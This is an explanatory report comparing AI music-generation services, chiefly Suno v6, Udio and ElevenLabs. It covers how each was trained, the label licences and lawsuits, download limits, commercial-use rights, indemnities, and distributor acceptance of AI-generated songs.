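Suno says the "user data" in v6 consists of preferences. Whenever someone asks for a song, Suno generates two versions and learns what people enjoy from signs of which one the user liked better. Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the data does not include audio uploaded by users, although its terms would allow it to train on those uploads.

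Critics may object that many of these choices were between songs from the older models, which had been trained on unlicensed recordings. To train a model on users' choices, a developer normally has to process both songs as well as the user's pick. If Suno did so, v6 learned partly from audio that the older models had generated. For example, if an older model had learned a way of building a chorus from Universal's pop records, and users kept choosing songs that used it, v6 could learn the same technique without processing a Universal recording.

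Universal and Sony make this kind of argument in their second suit against Suno. It is probably harder to win than their original claim, because US copyright in a recording does not cover imitations. The labels would have a stronger case if they could show that the older models generated near-copies of their recordings and that Suno used those copies to train v6.

Suno also kept its engineering knowledge. When asked how v6 could be better without Universal's and Sony's music, Brody said that many of the things that improve a model are "actually not the data it is trained on". This is encouraging for ElevenLabs, which trained v2 without major-label music if its claim about training data is true. But the labels can reply that Suno did much of its research on models trained on their recordings.

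Suno's *v6 FAQ* says users can still share, remaster and cover songs made with older models, though anything newly generated uses v6. Suno also moved custom models that users had made with v5.5 onto v6. A subscriber can download a song from 2025 and use it commercially on the same terms as a new one.

A business that chooses Suno for its licensed training should therefore check when a song was made. If the bakery generated a jingle with an older model last year, covering it with v6 would not fully solve the problem, because a cover is meant to keep the original melody.

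### What may Suno's customers do with their songs?

Suno used to let paying subscribers download as many songs as they liked. Since 3 September 2026, it has limited free users to seven downloads in total, Pro subscribers to 20 a month and Premier subscribers to 60 a month, according to Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Subscribers can buy more downloads. Only songs downloaded on a paid plan come with commercial rights, so free users cannot put their songs on Spotify or in advertisements.

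According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*, subscribers cannot release, sell or license a song in their library until they have used one of their downloads on it, even if the song is years old. Accounts fall under the free limits after cancellation, so it is safer for subscribers to download the songs they need before they cancel.

The limits leave plenty of room to experiment. Before September, the Pro plan included 2,500 credits a month, enough to generate 500 songs at ten credits for every two. If that allowance still applies, a Pro subscriber who uses all of it can now download 4% of those songs.

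ElevenLabs limits the minutes of music a customer can generate, whereas Suno limits downloads. ElevenLabs' Creator plan costs $22 a month and includes 62 minutes, enough for about 20 three-minute songs, including discarded attempts. Suno Pro costs $8 to $10 a month and allows 20 downloads, chosen from hundreds of generated songs. ElevenLabs can allow more short pieces, since a Creator customer can generate and download 124 jingles of 30 seconds, while each jingle uses one of Suno's 20 downloads. However, Suno counts a song and all its separate instrument parts as one download, according to its *Upcoming Changes FAQ*.

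The price difference is much larger for the bakery with six employees, which needs ElevenLabs' Scale plan at $299 a month and still could not advertise on the radio. Suno's announcement doesn't mention a limit on the size of the customer's business or an exclusion for radio or television, so the bakery might get a radio jingle for $10. It should still read the full terms before booking airtime, because Suno makes a subscriber's rights subject to its restrictions on commercial use.

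Suno's terms give subscribers a form of ownership similar to ElevenLabs'. Suno assigns its own rights in a song to the subscriber but does not promise that the song has any copyright. Under another clause, "applicable rights holders" may have a right to collect revenue from the distribution of songs on other platforms. The part that Music Business Worldwide quotes does not identify these rights holders, but the clause could mean that a music company takes a share when a Suno song earns money on Spotify.

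If a song infringes someone's copyright, Suno's customers are as exposed as ElevenLabs' self-serve customers. Suno requires its customers to indemnify it (ConductAtlas, *User Indemnification of Suno Parties*) and does not warrant that using a song will not infringe anyone's rights (ConductAtlas, *No Warranty Output Will Not Infringe Third-Party Rights*).

Suno caps its liability to a customer at the greater of $100 or the last six months' payments, according to ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service*. At the monthly price, the cap is $100 on Pro and $180 on Premier. ElevenLabs' cap is similar but counts twelve months of payments.

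### Udio's closed platform

Udio, by contrast, immediately stopped all downloads when it settled with Universal in October 2025, even of songs that subscribers had already made. After many subscribers complained, Udio opened a 48-hour window in early November for downloading existing songs. *AI Music Ownership Versus Licensing*, a note by the investment research company Sacra, describes the settlement as the end of user ownership on Udio.

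Udio now has licences from Universal, Warner, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe, more than Suno has. Users can make music and listen to it on Udio, but as of September 2026 they could not download it or distribute it elsewhere. The bakery could therefore use Udio only to try out ideas.

Udio and Suno, which both ripped training data from YouTube, now try to stop users from ripping songs from their own services. Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026) reports that Udio added copy protection to its streams in July 2026. The system works with Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's digital rights management (DRM) technologies, which encrypt a stream so that only an authorised player can use it. Suno relies on its contract, which forbids users to record or rip songs instead of downloading them.

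Universal and Udio also announced a new service when they settled, which they plan to train on licensed music. Universal was still developing it with Udio in September, according to ArtistDirect's *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform* (2026).

### Klay, Stability AI and Google

Klay, a music technology company, has the most complete set of major-label licences. By January 2026, it had signed separate agreements with Universal, Sony and Warner and with their publishing arms, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* (2026). These agreements cover recordings and compositions, and Klay's model trains only on licensed music. But Klay wants listeners to interact with music they already like, and presents its service as an alternative to song generators. It does not seem to have published any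 terms that give users the right to use its output in an advertisement.

Stability AI, best known for its image generators, aims its audio models more at professionals. It trained Stable Audio 2.0 on about 800,000 files from AudioSparx, a stock-music library that let its contributors opt out. ElevenLabs trained v1 on similar production music from SourceAudio, but the music's owners had to opt in. Sacra's *Udio Warner Licensed AI Music Deal* notes that Stability has since made agreements with Universal and Warner, but these do not show that Stable Audio 2.0 was trained on either label's recordings.

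Google sells access to its Lyria music models through Google Cloud. When it introduced Lyria there in April 2025, it advertised a copyright indemnity for its generative media services, which ElevenLabs' self-serve customers do not get. Google's indemnity covers only the services on a published list, so a business is covered only if its version of Lyria is listed. Google has been less open about Lyria's training music, but a customer may find an indemnity more useful than a vague assurance about licences.

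### The three main services compared

The table covers the services customers are most likely to compare. The ElevenLabs column describes ElevenCreative, the product the company recommends for business use. Dates show when each rule took effect or when the information was current.

| | ElevenLabs | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated source of training music** | "Only" licensed data (May 2026); made "in partnership with" artists, labels and publishers (November 2026) | Licensed music and user preferences for v6 (September 2026) | Existing models: recordings that include audio from YouTube (April 2026) |
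| **Major-label licences** | Universal, for a separate platform (September 2026) | Warner (November 2025) | Universal (October 2025) and Warner (November 2025) |
| **Pending suits over music** | None known (December 2026) | Universal and Sony, publishers, musicians, and societies in Germany, Denmark and Canada (November 2026) | Sony and independent musicians (December 2026) |
| **Downloads** | None on Free; 30 to 4,000 minutes a month on paid self-serve plans (October 2026) | Seven in total on Free; 20 a month on Pro; 60 on Premier, with no limit in Suno Studio (September 2026) | None (September 2026) |
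| **Commercial use** | Paid self-serve plans, except film, television, radio and larger games; Enterprise Music covers these (October 2026) | Downloads on Pro and Premier, except remixes; none on Free (September 2026) | None outside Udio (September 2026) |
| **Indemnity** | Customer indemnifies ElevenLabs; some Enterprise customers get an indemnity, which may not cover music (October 2026) | Customer indemnifies Suno, which gives no warranty against infringement (September 2026) | Matters little while tracks stay on Udio (September 2026) |

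Having more major-label licences does not mean a service gives its customers more rights, because music companies attach conditions to those licences. Udio has more of them than Suno, but its customers can do less with the music they make. ElevenLabs offers broad commercial use of v2 without a major-label licence for that model.

### Do licences for famous music keep tracks on the platform?

Music companies have good reason to keep remixes of famous songs on one platform, where they can count plays, pay the artist and remove a remix if the artist objects. All of this becomes much harder once a fan has downloaded the file. A remix contains an existing composition and often part of an existing recording, so if the bakery used a downloaded remix of a Warner singer's song in an advertisement, it would need the same sync and master licences as for the original.

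A newly generated tune should not contain anyone's existing song, so a music company has less reason to control where it is distributed. Venable recommends dividing permissions in a similar way, with closed platforms for fan remixes, and downloads and commercial warranties for professional work.

A major-label licence does not have to keep users' songs on the platform. Suno trained v6 on Warner's music under licence and still lets subscribers take their songs elsewhere. But the licence does not let users rework Warner's recordings. Suno blocks prompts that directly ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist or song, and Brody describes its output as "an original creation".

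That will change if Suno's next plan succeeds. The company wants to offer "opt-in experiences" built around individual artists, who would be paid to take part. The Rundown AI's *Suno launches v6 with music partners and plans paid fan remixes* (2026) suggests that paid remixes could give major artists a new reason to join. The singer Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. Brody has warned that ownership will work differently for such music, "because it's no longer original music creation". For some time, Suno has similarly barred everyone from using remixes of its users' songs commercially, even if they downloaded them on a paid plan.

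ElevenLabs makes the same distinction within ElevenMusic, where users can download their own songs but not tracks that reference other artists' songs. The company, app and subscription are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the music. ElevenCreative lets paid users export their tracks, and its customers may not name artists or songs in their prompts. The planned remix platform with Universal will further test this explanation once the companies announce whether users can export remixes.

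Udio fits this pattern less well. It blocks all downloads, including those of original tunes that refer to no artist. Warner licensed both Udio and Suno, so the same label does not always insist on a closed platform. Universal has promoted closed platforms more firmly, and Udio settled with Universal first. Suno's many paying subscribers may also have helped it negotiate better terms with Warner.

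Besides remixes, labels worry about the quantity of generated music. The terms Warner announced with its settlement already included monthly download limits, even for songs that resemble nobody's work. Suno says the limits are meant to stop people from exporting songs in bulk, often to earn royalties from fake streams. Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, its editing program, so the limits will slow careless spammers more than determined ones.

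Services that have permission to let users remix famous songs usually ban them from taking the results elsewhere, but a service that has permission to train on those songs can still allow downloads. For an advertiser who needs a usable track, a service's licences for famous artists matter less than what the contract allows for original music.

### Which songs will distributors accept?

Even when a service lets users download a song, a musician usually needs a distributor to put it on Spotify or Apple Music. On 30 April 2026, Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore announced that they would block AI-generated tracks from unlicensed services, according to Music Business Worldwide. Believe had licensed ElevenLabs but not Suno, so the policy would allow tracks made with ElevenLabs and block those made with Suno.

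Believe changed its position on Suno less than five months later. The two companies announced a partnership on 8 September, the day before v6 came out. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno songs can now become eligible for distribution through Believe and TuneCore. It is unclear whether this includes songs from Suno's retired models. Believe has a reason to keep refusing those songs if its concern is unlicensed training.

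Believe's policy rewards developers who pay for music, which is a defensible aim. But Believe accepts services based on licences that it also earns money from, so its acceptance is not a neutral judgement of how a model was trained. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno when Believe signed.

To enforce such a policy, a distributor has to know which service made a song. Suno has promised to adopt new watermarks and fingerprints and to work with distribution platforms against fraud. Its terms allow it to mark each song with the customer's plan and whether the download was permitted. A distributor that could read these marks might reject a song from a free account or one recorded from a stream. The EU's AI Act required generative services that were on the market before 2 August 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output by 2 December.

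These rules affect the bakery only if it wants to release its jingle as a song, because an online advertisement does not need a music distributor. A musician planning an album should ask the distributor which services, models and plans it accepts before making the first track, and keep the answer with proof of when each song was made.
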